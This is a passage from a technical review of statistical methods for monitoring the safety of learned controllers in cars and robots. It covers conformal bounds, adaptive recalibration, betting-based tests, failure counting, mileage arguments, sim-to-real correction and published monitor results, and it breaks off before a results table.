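
To choose ε, Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 runs from each of the two distributions and compared the prediction errors, which gave an estimated shift of 0.142. Engineers who had 1,000 runs with known outcomes from the new conditions could calibrate on those and would not need to widen anything. Zhao and colleagues say they made the estimate only to validate the method, and that ε can be a tuning parameter in practice. The guarantee then depends on engineers guessing an ε at least as large as the actual shift.

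The size of the shift also depends on where engineers measure it. In the F-16 test, the small difference in noise accumulates over 106 steps, and the total variation between complete runs is about 0.74, far above the accepted failure rate of 0.20. The method works only because the prediction errors shift much less. But engineers can't measure this smaller shift until they have outcomes from the new conditions. They can see a shift in the images sooner, but it may be so large that no finite bound covers it.

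In both of their simulations, Lin and colleagues found shifts too large for the method to handle. They accepted a failure rate of 0.10, but the estimated shift in the errors was 0.142 and 0.159 even under familiar conditions. It rose to as much as 0.251 for the hallway car and 0.454 for the race car. The small calibration sets probably inflated these estimates.

However, the paper's comparison with the robust method is hard to trust. For the hallway car under familiar conditions, it reports 41% coverage for the robust bound and 92% for the ordinary one. A robust bound computed from the same errors can't be tighter than the ordinary bound, so its coverage can't be lower. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

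Like the ordinary conformal bound, the robust bound applies to the safety margin. It can trigger an alarm, but it does not give the probability that the current window is safe.

### Adjusting the bound after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about the size of the shift. The monitor widens its bound after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit. Let δ be the target miss rate and δₜ the rate for which the monitor currently calibrates. After each outcome, the monitor sets

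δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held. Lin and colleagues use a target of 0.10 and a learning rate γ of 0.005. A miss therefore lowers δₜ by 0.0045, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

If δₜ falls to zero or below, the bound becomes infinite and can't be missed. When δₜ starts at 0.10, it takes 23 misses in a row to reach this point. The number of misses in T windows therefore never exceeds 0.10T + 21, regardless of the weather or the quality of the predictor. After 1,000 windows, the miss rate is at most 12.1%.

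The guarantee limits the total number of misses, but it doesn't prevent them from falling in the most dangerous windows. Suppose the car crosses a wet patch for one second in every ten, which is 20 windows out of 200. The bound could hold in all 180 dry windows and fail in all 20 wet ones. The hits raise δₜ by 180 × 0.0005 = 0.09 and the misses lower it by 20 × 0.0045 = 0.09, so δₜ returns to its starting value and the cycle can repeat forever. The long-run miss rate would then be exactly 10%, even though the bound fails in every wet window.

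The guarantee also doesn't rule out a crash without warning. Lin and colleagues prove that if the monitor raises no alarm during a run, at least about 90% of the windows are safe on average, apart from an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. In their hallway simulation, a run ends at a collision or after 200 steps, and the horizon is five steps. A collision therefore makes only about five windows unsafe, so the theorem would still hold even if every run ended in a collision without an alarm.

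The correction also comes late, because the monitor can't score a prediction until its window ends. This delay is minor when the window is five steps, but with the car's five-second horizon, the monitor makes another 100 reports before it can fully score the first one from a wet road. It could register some misses earlier, since the smallest distance to the edge so far can't increase during the window, but the published algorithm waits for the full window.

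As printed, the algorithm also compares the error of the prediction made five steps ago with the wrong bound. It uses the current bound instead of the older one used for the alarm decision at that time. The proof therefore covers how well the bound fits the window that has just ended, but the monitor applies the bound to the window that is just beginning. The difference should be small if conditions change slowly, but it could matter with a horizon of 100 steps.

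A wider bound compensates for a poor predictor by raising more alarms. To limit these alarms, Lin and colleagues add incremental learning. The monitor saves the stretches of driving where its prediction was far off, sorts them into clusters of similar motion, and trains an additional predictor for each cluster. While the car drives, the monitor uses the predictor whose training data best match the recent motion. It keeps the original predictor instead of replacing it with a retrained one, which did better at the corners of the hallway but worse on the straights.

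In the results below, each cell gives the share of failures missed, followed by the share of alarms that were correct:

| Method | Five lidar beams missing | Strong lidar noise | Up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a bound | 52% / 100% | 21% / 97% | 18% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal bound | 44% / 85% | 10% / 79% | 10% / 67% |
| Adaptive bound | 44% / 92% | 4% / 61% | 3% / 54% |
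| Adaptive bound with incremental learning | 6% / 76% | 2% / 79% | 2% / 59% |

When lidar beams were missing, the adaptive bound missed as many failures as the ordinary one, and the entire improvement came from retraining. Retraining also raised the average warning time from 3.1 to 4.75 steps, out of a possible five. But retraining requires recorded driving in the new conditions, and in the missing-beam case Lin and colleagues gave extra weight to runs that ended in crashes, which are expensive to collect on a real road. The monitor also received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, which a camera would not provide.

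Like the robust method, this one produces a bound on the margin and an alarm. The 90% is how often the bound holds over a long period, so displaying it as the safety probability for the next five seconds would be a mistake.

### Adapting the network to new images without labels

If the network can adapt to the images alone, it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Mao and colleagues use an existing method, marginal entropy minimization, to adapt the evaluator in their composite predictor this way. The evaluator had made many mistakes on distorted forecast images.

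For each image, the method creates several altered copies, for example by rotating the image, shifting it or changing its contrast. The evaluator scores every copy, and the average gives a probability p̄ for "safe". The method then changes the evaluator's parameters by one small step in the direction that reduces the entropy,

−p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄).

Entropy is highest at p̄ = 0.5 and falls to zero as p̄ approaches 0 or 1. The step therefore pushes the evaluator towards the same, more confident prediction for all the copies. This makes sense if rotation and contrast don't affect whether the car is on the track, and if p̄ was already on the correct side of 0.5.

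Mao and colleagues labelled 500 heavily distorted forecast images by hand for each system and compared the original evaluator with the adapted one:

| System | Missed failures, original | Missed failures, adapted | F1, original | F1, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 52.8% | 7.1% | 63.9 | 81.7 |
| Cart-pole | 21.5% | 16.7% | 67.2 | 76.5 |
| Donkey car | 18.3% | 9.2% | 93.0 | 94.1 |

The improvement for the racing car is too large to be chance, but the one for the cart-pole is less certain because, if half of the 500 images were unsafe, the adapted evaluator missed about 42 failures instead of 54. An evaluator that classified latent states instead of images missed 18.3% of failures without adaptation. On ordinary cart-pole images, adaptation raised the share of failures missed from 0.5% to 1.3%, and on a mixture of ordinary and distorted images it made almost no difference.

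These results are for labels, and Mao and colleagues do not report the adapted evaluator's calibration error. There is reason to expect poor calibration, because the method favours confident scores whether or not the evidence supports them. Suppose 60% of cases with a certain level of image blur are safe, and the evaluator correctly gives one such image a score of 0.60. Raising the score to 0.90 would reduce the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33, so the method moves a correct probability towards an incorrect one. If the car is off the track, the same change makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

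A recalibration curve fitted to the original evaluator won't calibrate the adapted one, which gives different scores. Engineers would need to run the adaptation on held-out images with known outcomes and fit a new curve to the results. Until then, the adapted evaluator's label can trigger an alarm, but its score should not be read as a safety probability.

Adaptation also addresses only one kind of shift. The test used distorted images from the forecaster, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar motion of the car is a separate problem. On a wet road, for example, the images may be clear while the car slides farther than the forecaster predicts. For such cases, they rely on their conformal intervals, which they say become wider in unfamiliar situations. But the width for each bin is fixed before the car drives, so the interval widens only if the monitor's prediction falls in a bin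 with a larger bound.

### Testing the assumptions during operation

A monitor can also keep its original guarantee and continuously test whether the guarantee's assumptions still hold. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for barrier functions, which bound the probability of failure as long as their value does not rise on average. A function learned from data may violate this condition in some states, or may start to violate it when the road changes.

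The test works like a series of bets against the condition. The evidence M starts at 1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ, and after the step it multiplies M by

1 + λ · (new barrier value − old barrier value).

With a stake of 5, a rise in the barrier value from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the evidence M by 1.10, and a fall to 0.08 multiplies it by 0.90. If the barrier value does not rise on average, M does not grow on average either. In that case, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. To limit false alarms to 5% of runs, the monitor raises the alarm when M reaches 20.

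This limit holds even though the monitor checks the evidence after every step. An ordinary 5% significance test, repeated 20 times a second on the growing data, would eventually raise a false alarm in almost every run. But the limit applies to each run separately, so 100 runs under a valid barrier function could still produce about five false alarms.

Cao and colleagues raise the stake when recent barrier values have risen steadily and stop betting when they have fallen. They cap the stake at one divided by the current barrier value so that the evidence cannot become negative. They also let engineers vary the alarm threshold during a run. By default, the threshold starts about 55 times higher than 1/α and falls to 1/α by step 400, which makes a brief disturbance at the start less likely to trigger an alarm. A threshold that starts lower detects problems earlier, but Cao and colleagues prove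 that a threshold that is below 1/α at even one step cannot keep the false alarm rate at α in all cases.

Unlike the adaptive bound, the test doesn't need to wait for a whole horizon, because every step supplies new evidence. But it tests the barrier condition, and Cao and colleagues say that an alarm does not predict entry into the unsafe region. A failure can also occur without an alarm. Suppose the barrier value starts at 0.10 and rises at every step until it reaches 1 at the edge of the unsafe region. With the limit on stakes, the evidence can't exceed 1/0.10 = 10, so it never reaches the 20 needed for an alarm. The original guarantee allowed a 10% chance of failure, so a single failure is too weak as evidence to reject it at the 5% level.

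Cao and colleagues also combined the monitor with a preset intervention for a robot controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. This reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the barrier calculation and test took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

The test raises an alarm when the safety guarantee may no longer hold. Until then, the safety probability is still the one the barrier function implies, here at least 0.90. An alarm gives engineers reason to distrust that number, but the test doesn't calculate a new one.

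### Keeping separate estimates for each situation

The wet-road example suggests a simpler remedy, which is to count outcomes on wet and dry roads separately. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, develop this idea for parts of a driving system that use machine learning. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, strong wind, night", and keep a count of successes and failures for each one. The estimated success probability starts at 0.5 and moves towards the observed fraction as cases accumulate:

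(successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

They applied the method to a network that detects objects in images from a large collection of driving scenes. The results for detecting people were:

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

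The overall estimate is far too high for fog, although it appears very precise because it rests on almost 25,000 cases. The estimate for fog is uncertain because it rests on only 22 cases. If those cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate in fog would be about 8% to 45%. The range is probably wider, since several of the people may appear in the same image.

The counts are useful only if the system can identify its current situation. When the situation is uncertain, Herd and colleagues divide each outcome among the possible situations. If rain has a probability of 0.8, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. This makes the estimates for the two conditions too similar, and more data does not correct the error. Suppose half of all windows are wet, with safe fractions of 0.89 on wet roads and 0.99 on dry ones. A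 rain sensor always gives one condition a probability of 0.8, and that condition is the true one 80% of the time, so the sensor is perfectly calibrated. The estimated safe fraction for wet roads still settles at 0.92, which understates the risk of failure by more than a quarter.

Assigning cases to the wrong situation does more harm when the correct counts are small, as they are for rare situations. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-weather cases into the counts for fog and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear-weather cases would raise it from 0.25 to about 0.50. The formula also implies that the stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because the misplaced cases count as additional evidence, although the paper says the uncertainty rises.

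This method gives the probability that one component works correctly, such as by detecting a person who is in view, rather than the probability of safe operation. Missing a pedestrian on the far pavement may not affect safety, and a car can crash even if it detects every pedestrian. To obtain a safety probability, engineers would have to count safe and unsafe windows in each situation instead. For the wet-road example, this gives the correct values of 0.99 and 0.89.

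Collecting enough data takes a long time when a situation is rare. The binning guarantee described earlier needed about 4,300 independent windows in a bin to justify a threshold of 0.98 when the observed safe fraction was 0.99. Suppose fog at dawn or dusk occurred in about 1 window in 1,100, the same rate as among the people in these images. Engineers would then have to record nearly five million windows to get 4,300 with such fog. At five seconds per window, that is about nine months of continuous driving.

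## Checking a reported probability against counted failures

Engineers can test a monitor's reported probabilities by counting failures. They run the controller, record each reported probability and note whether the system stayed safe over the prediction horizon that followed. They then group similar probabilities into bins and count the failures in each bin.

The observed fraction varies by chance, so each bin also needs an interval. An exact binomial interval contains all the failure rates that fit the count. At 95% confidence, it excludes a rate if that rate would produce so many failures, or so few, with a probability below 2.5%. Suppose that a test of monitors B and D from the earlier example gives these counts, and that the windows are independent:

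| Windows | Failures | Interval for the safe fraction | B's report | D's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 9 | 0.981 to 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 hard | 41 | 0.487 to 0.687 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

D's report of 0.999 is outside the interval, so the test detects the overstatement. Its report of 0.50 is inside the interval, although the long-run safe fraction is 0.59, because a hundred windows are too few to detect an error of nine percentage points.

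The exact interval needs less data than the earlier binning bounds because it uses the exact distribution of a count rather than an inequality. If 99% of the windows in a bin are safe, about 1,500 windows are enough to show that the true fraction is at least 0.98, compared with about 4,300 for the earlier bound. Both figures are for a 0.5% chance of error in each of ten bins. With 95% intervals instead, even a perfectly calibrated monitor could have a 40% chance of failing the test in at least one of the ten bins.

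### How many windows a high report requires

If the failure rate is r, then n independent windows are all safe with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A test without failures rules out the rate r at 95% confidence once this probability falls to 0.05, which requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

Every failure during the test raises the number:

| Safety probability to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
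|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A good monitor can easily fail such a test. Suppose that windows reported at 0.999 fail only once in 2,000, half as often as the report implies. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 windows is then 22%. For a good chance of passing, engineers have to plan a longer test and decide beforehand how many failures they will accept.

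### The mileage argument

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to road deaths, using the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur, and would take the same fleet 400 years.

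At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 0.035 miles in five seconds. At the human death rate, the probability that a five-second window passes without a death is 0.9999999996, and checking a report of that probability would take nearly eight billion windows. Engineers can therefore only check reports about more frequent events. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by the same calculation, checking a report about injuries would take about four million miles.

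Fleets have grown since 2016. The robotaxi company Waymo counts over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which is almost the required distance, but its vehicles have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell, and another car then hit the rider, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The national human rate includes all road deaths, whoever is at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. That rate also covers every kind of road, whereas Waymo drives in a few metropolitan areas.

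### What prior evidence can save

Engineers usually have some evidence of safety before the first test drive, and a Bayesian calculation can take it into account. But the calculation normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this belief gives the least confidence in the claim.

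Let θ be the confidence that the car meets its goal, ε the failure rate set as the goal, and p the higher rate that engineers want to rule out. If there are no failures, the worst prior puts the failure rate at ε with probability θ and just above p otherwise. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are approximately

θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(p − ε)).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, and 69 million miles of driving raise them to 19 to 1. With θ = 0.1, reaching the same odds takes 476 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The formula requires about the same distance as theirs when θ = 0.5. With θ = 0.95, the odds start at 19 to 1 and the formula requires no driving, so the conclusion comes entirely from the prior.

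The saving also applies to a monitor's bins. If engineers are 90% confident that windows reported at 0.999 fail at most once in 10,000, they need only about 830 safe windows instead of 3,000. But they need grounds for that confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest verifying simple backup systems and looking at the record of similar products. A learned monitor is hard to verify and often has no such record.

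Prior evidence also can't support a claim stricter than the original goal, however far the car drives, and it loses much of its value after a single failure. The method needs a lower limit for the failure rate, which the paper sets at 1 in 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, under the worst prior, a car that met its goal had exactly this rate, which would make the death almost impossible. By the paper's formula, the required distance then rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. This distance depends strongly on the lower limit, and would be about 710 million miles with a limit of 1 in 10¹¹ miles.

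Changing the software creates a similar problem. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version has to drive another 19 million miles if engineers are 99% sure that it is no worse, or 170 million if they are only 80% sure. Retraining a monitor or its controller also raises the question of how far the windows from earlier tests still apply.

### Overlapping windows

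All these numbers hold only if the windows are independent. But a monitor that reports ten times a second with a five-second horizon starts 50 windows before the first one ends, and consecutive windows share 4.9 of their five seconds.

Three thousand safe windows from this monitor may therefore represent only five minutes of driving. Five minutes contains 60 separate five-second periods, and 60 independent safe windows support a safety probability of 0.95, not 0.999. Collecting 3,000 windows that don't overlap takes more than four hours of driving. Even these may depend on each other, because the weather, light and tyre condition often stay the same throughout a run.

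The usual remedy is to resample whole runs. A computer draws 100 runs at random, with replacement, from the 100 recorded, and keeps all the windows of each. It calculates the failure rate in the bin and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the calculated rates form the interval.

Suppose each of the 100 runs contributes 40 windows with a report of 0.98. In two runs, all 40 windows are unsafe, and in the other 98 they are all safe. The failure rate is 2%, as reported, but the intervals differ widely:

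| Method | Interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Exact, treating 4,000 windows as independent | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| Resampling whole runs | 0% to 5% |
| Exact, counting 2 failed runs out of 100 | 0.2% to 7.0% |

Resampling corrects most of the false precision, but its upper limit is still too low because it relies on only two failed runs. If no run fails, resampling gives an upper limit of zero, so engineers should instead pick one window at random from each run and use the exact interval. Checking a reported probability of 0.999 this way takes about 3,000 runs. If runs on the same day share conditions, they are not independent, so engineers should resample whole days instead of runs.

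### Outcomes that the fallback hides

If a fallback takes over whenever the reported probability of safe operation drops below 0.9, engineers cannot observe what the learned controller would have done in those windows. These are the windows where the monitor predicts that failure is most likely, and their outcomes would show whether the fallback was necessary. Statisticians call such missing outcomes censored.

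Outcomes are also missing from higher bins, because a report can start at 0.95 and fall below 0.9 a second later, which triggers the fallback. Suppose 1,000 windows start with a report of 0.95. The car stays safe to the end in 930 and fails in ten, and the fallback interrupts the other 60. Leaving out the interrupted windows gives a safe fraction of 0.989. But the true fraction could be anywhere from 0.93, if all 60 would have failed, to 0.99, if none would have. That range includes 0.95, so the test can't show whether the monitor overstates safety.

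One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to judge each interruption afterwards. Kalra and Paddock describe how test drivers take control when a failure seems imminent, and developers later analyse what the car would have done. Part of the result then depends on the developers' judgement or on a simulator instead of an observed outcome.

Engineers can also have the monitor record its reports without ever triggering the fallback. Every window then runs to its end, but the fallback no longer prevents failures. This is acceptable in a simulator or with a small car on a padded track.

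On public roads, companies can leave a human in control and run the learned software in the background. Herd and colleagues recommend this "shadow mode" for collecting evidence about individual components, such as an object detector. It works less well for checking a safety probability, which predicts what will happen when the learned controller drives. If the human brakes earlier than the controller would have, the recorded outcome doesn't show what would have happened under the controller.

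Where failure is harmless, engineers can let a random share of the low reports continue. Suppose the controller stays in charge in 10% of the windows with a report below 0.9. Each of these windows then stands for ten, so it gets a weight of ten:

| Report | Windows | Continued | Failures seen | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 900 | 900 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

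The weighted failure rate is 58 out of 1,000, or 5.8%. Without weights, it would be 22 out of 910, or 2.4%. The estimate for the low reports is still rough, because four failures in ten windows are compatible with a failure rate from 12% to 74%. A window whose report starts above 0.9 and falls below it during the window also gets a weight of ten if it continues, and is excluded if it doesn't.

The random choice of whether to continue has to apply to the whole episode. If the system chose again at every report, with a 10% chance of continuing each time, almost no window would last for 50 reports. The chance of continuing must also be above zero for every kind of window. If the fallback always takes over when the reported probability is below 0.5, weighting cannot recover the missing outcomes for those windows.

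Engineers sometimes reweight existing records without randomised interventions. They estimate the chance of an intervention from the recorded conditions and use the chance of no intervention in the same way. This assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the intervention and the outcome. If a test driver took over because of a child at the kerb whom the cameras missed, the remaining windows are safer than they appear, and the weights can't correct for it. The method can't be used at all when an automatic threshold triggers the interventions with no random exceptions.

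### Making failures frequent in simulation

A simulator can run dangerous cases to the end, but ordinary simulation uses most of its runs on safe ones. Suppose a strong crosswind occurs in 1% of runs and makes the car fail in 5% of those, while the car never fails in calm air. The failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so 10,000 simulated runs contain about five failures, and the estimated failure rate has a typical error of about 45%.

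Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for it. If half of the 10,000 runs have a crosswind, about 250 fail. Each crosswind run gets a weight of

natural probability / simulated probability = 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02,

so the 250 failures count as five. The estimated rate is again 1 in 2,000, but the typical error falls to about 6%.

Engineers have to weight the safe runs in a bin as well as the failures. For example, a bin might contain 200 crosswind runs with ten failures and 1,000 calm runs with none, for a raw failure rate of 0.8%. If each calm run has a weight of 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 and each crosswind run has a weight of 0.02, the weighted failure rate is 0.2 out of 1,984, or about 0.01%. A monitor that reported a 0.999 probability of safety for these runs, equivalent to a 0.1% failure rate, would seem badly overconfident without the weights, but it understates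 safety.

The method assumes that the natural probability of each condition is known and that the sampling includes every way of failing. If engineers simulated only crosswinds, they would miss failures caused by glare. The method also assumes that the simulated car fails as often in a crosswind as the real one. Mahboob, Chen and Weng point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) that robotics studies typically use the simulator only to choose informative real tests, and then weight the real outcomes. This avoids depending on the simulated failure rate but requires real tests in dangerous conditions.

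### Correcting simulated rates with real trials

Simulated success rates can be far from the real ones even when they rank controllers correctly. *SimFoundry* (2026) compared learned robot controllers at stacking dishes. One succeeded in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones, and another in 40% of real trials but none of the simulated ones. The simulator ranked these two controllers correctly, but its failure rates would be useless for checking a reported probability.

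Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct such errors with paired trials. They run some situations both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. The corrected failure rate is

simulated rate in all runs + average of (real − simulated) outcomes in the pairs.

Suppose that 9% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. In 100 other runs, each carried out both in reality and in simulation, ten real runs and eight simulated ones fail. The simulator therefore understates the failure rate by 2 percentage points in these pairs, and adding this correction to the 9% gives an estimate of 11%. The estimate is more precise when the same runs fail in both versions. If seven failures coincide, the standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the real trials alone. If none coincide, it rises to 4.2 points,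 and engineers would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

In the robot experiments, the savings also depended on the correlation between real and simulated scores. With 60 paired trials of picking up and placing objects, the method saved over 25% of the real trials for one controller, where the correlation was 0.72, and over 20% for another, where it was 0.59. It saved nothing when the correlation was close to zero. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction and notes that extra simulations narrow the interval only down to a limit set by the variation in the paired differences.

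The guarantee holds for any number of trials, but it assumes that the situations in the pairs and in the extra simulations are independent draws from one source. The robot experiments did not fully meet this condition, because they used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated objects came from an online collection. The intervals are therefore less certain than the theorem implies.

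Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated outcomes by a coefficient that shrinks when the simulator is a poor guide. With n pairs, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ, the best coefficient reduces the variance of the estimate to

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

times that of the real trials alone. In theory, a useless simulator then does no harm, although engineers have to estimate the coefficient from the data. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 real driving episodes gave the precision of about 807.

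For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues trained a network on some of the pairs of results to predict the real one from the simulated one, which reduced the variance by 6%. They write that the same reduction without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6% more would have been enough.

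Mahboob and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need an accurate simulator. It uses simulations to bet on whether the next real result will be above or below the current estimate, then weights the real results in proportion to the bets. They prove that this helps only if the weights reduce variance by more than the squared bias they introduce. In a count of failures, the least variable trials are mostly those that are almost certain to be safe, so giving them more weight could make the estimated failure rate too low.

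A simpler approach is to test whether the simulator agrees with reality and, if it does, trust it. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) resamples 20 real and 20 simulated trials and counts them as consistent if the interval for the difference includes zero. This test is weak with so few trials. If each trial is scored only as a success or failure, success rates of 70% in simulation and 45% in reality would usually pass.

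None of these corrections removes the need for many real trials when failures are rare. A real run may fail when its simulated counterpart doesn't, and the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by up to the rate of such cases. If engineers see no such cases in 100 pairs, their rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Without further assumptions about the simulator, supporting a reported probability of 0.999 takes about 3,000 independent pairs, which is as many real runs as a test without simulation needs. The monitor may also report different probabilities for the two runs in a pair, which can put them in different bins.

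## Results on robots, cars and aircraft

Recent tests on physical robot arms used 20 to 40 runs per task, too few to check a reported probability of 0.999, which takes about 3,000 independent runs. Most of the monitors tested raise an alarm instead of reporting a probability, so the published results are mainly counts of missed failures and false alarms.

Hardware tests of failure predictors with guaranteed error bounds go back to at least 2022, when Alec Farid and colleagues trained predictors for a camera-guided drone and a robot arm that grasps objects. Their method gives upper bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms in new environments, and the observed rates were close to those bounds. In the same year, Rachel Luo and colleagues used conformal prediction to keep the rate of missed failures below a chosen level in a driver-warning system and a grasping task. These bounds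 limit how often an alarm system errs but do not give the probability that the current run will fail.

### An alarm that needs two warning signs

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the recent images are unfamiliar and the controller's planned movements are scattered. It measures unfamiliarity by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and engineers train the second to reproduce the first's output on images from successful runs. The outputs nearly match on images similar to the training images and usually differ on unfamiliar ones.

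The controllers in these tests choose their movements partly at random, so FIPER can sample 30 to 256 plans for the same image. It divides the space around the robot into cells, finds the share p of plans that lead to each cell, and calculates the entropy,

−Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, and 16 of 32 plans go to one cell on the left and 16 to one cell on the right. The entropy is 1 bit, compared with 5 bits if all 32 plans go to different cells. The variance of the plans could be high in both cases, although only the scattered plans suggest that the controller has no clear strategy.

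FIPER adds up each score over the most recent steps and compares the two sums with their thresholds. The results were:

| Task | Test runs | Failures | Missed failures | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, simulated | 400 | about 140 | 25% | 43% | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks, simulated | 800 | about 464 | 16% | 38% | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shape, simulated | 300 | about 197 | 2% | 56% | 0.32 |
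| Folding a rope, real | 20 | 10 | 0% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair, real | 20 | about 7 | 0% | 7% | 0.27 |

The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a fraction of the longest permitted run. All the rates are averages over ten alarm thresholds and five training runs.

The chair recordings come from tests of an earlier monitor, Sentinel, which checks for inconsistent behaviour and for a lack of progress in the task (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). When Römer and colleagues ran Sentinel's consistency check on these recordings, it detected every failure but raised false alarms in 25% of the successful runs.

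### What 20 real runs can show

FIPER appears to work better on real robots than in simulation, but the real tests are too small to establish this. In the rope task, the arm had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape within 70 decisions. The researchers provoked failures by moving the rope before the start or by twisting it so that it sprang back after the arm had put it down. The rates in the table correspond to these counts, with exact 95% intervals:

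| Rope folding | Count | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| False alarms | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Alarms followed by failure | 10 of 13 | 46% to 95% |
| Runs without an alarm that failed | 0 of 7 | 0% to 41% |

FIPER might therefore miss almost a third of failures in this task, which would be a higher miss rate than in any of the three simulated tasks. The interval for its false alarm rate includes the rates from all three simulated tasks.

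The lower half of the table also depends on the failure rate, which the researchers raised to 50% by disturbing the rope. In that test, 77% of alarms were followed by a failure, but this figure could mislead an operator in ordinary use. If only 5% of ordinary runs failed, and the monitor still caught every failure and raised false alarms in 30% of successful runs, only 15% of alarms would be followed by a failure.

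### A guarantee that the best results leave behind

Römer and colleagues prove that their conformal thresholds limit how often a successful run under familiar conditions triggers an alarm. But the results above use a different threshold, which has no such guarantee. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average score at each step, and it treats the steps separately, so a long run has many chances to cross it. Averaged over the five tasks, the three types of threshold performed as follows:

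| Threshold | Missed failures | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varying during the run | 28% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Conformal, constant | 41% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Varying, without a guarantee | 9% | 35% | 0.30 |

The conformal thresholds also failed to keep false alarms within the set limits. The researchers set limits from 1% to 10%, averaging 5.5%, but observed false alarms in 13% to 16% of successful runs. One reason is that many test runs took place under changed conditions, such as different block sizes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, although the proof requires separate ones.

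The real tasks had only ten calibration runs each, too few for the stricter false alarm limits. At a limit of 10%, the conformal rule for a constant threshold takes the highest of the ten scores. At any limit below 1 in 11, the rule as printed gives no finite threshold, so a monitor that followed it would never raise an alarm.

The researchers chose the number of recent steps and the type of threshold that gave the best overall score across the five tasks. They apparently used the test runs to choose, which would make the published rates somewhat too favourable.

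### Forecasting the result of a movement

Unlike FIPER, the monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) forecasts what the planned movements will lead to. It has a detector, which gives the current camera images a risk score, and a predictor, which also receives the movements that the controller is about to make. The predictor forecasts the compressed representation that the detector would compute after those movements, usually ten control steps later. The detector's last layer then scores the forecast. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

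Unlike FIPER, ReAP learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. It needed 300 training runs for a set of ten simulated tasks and 40 to 200 for each task on a real robot.

The clearest results are for two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, which controlled a simulated arm in those ten tasks. With each part of the monitor set to allow false alarms in 15% of successful runs, one training run gave these counts:

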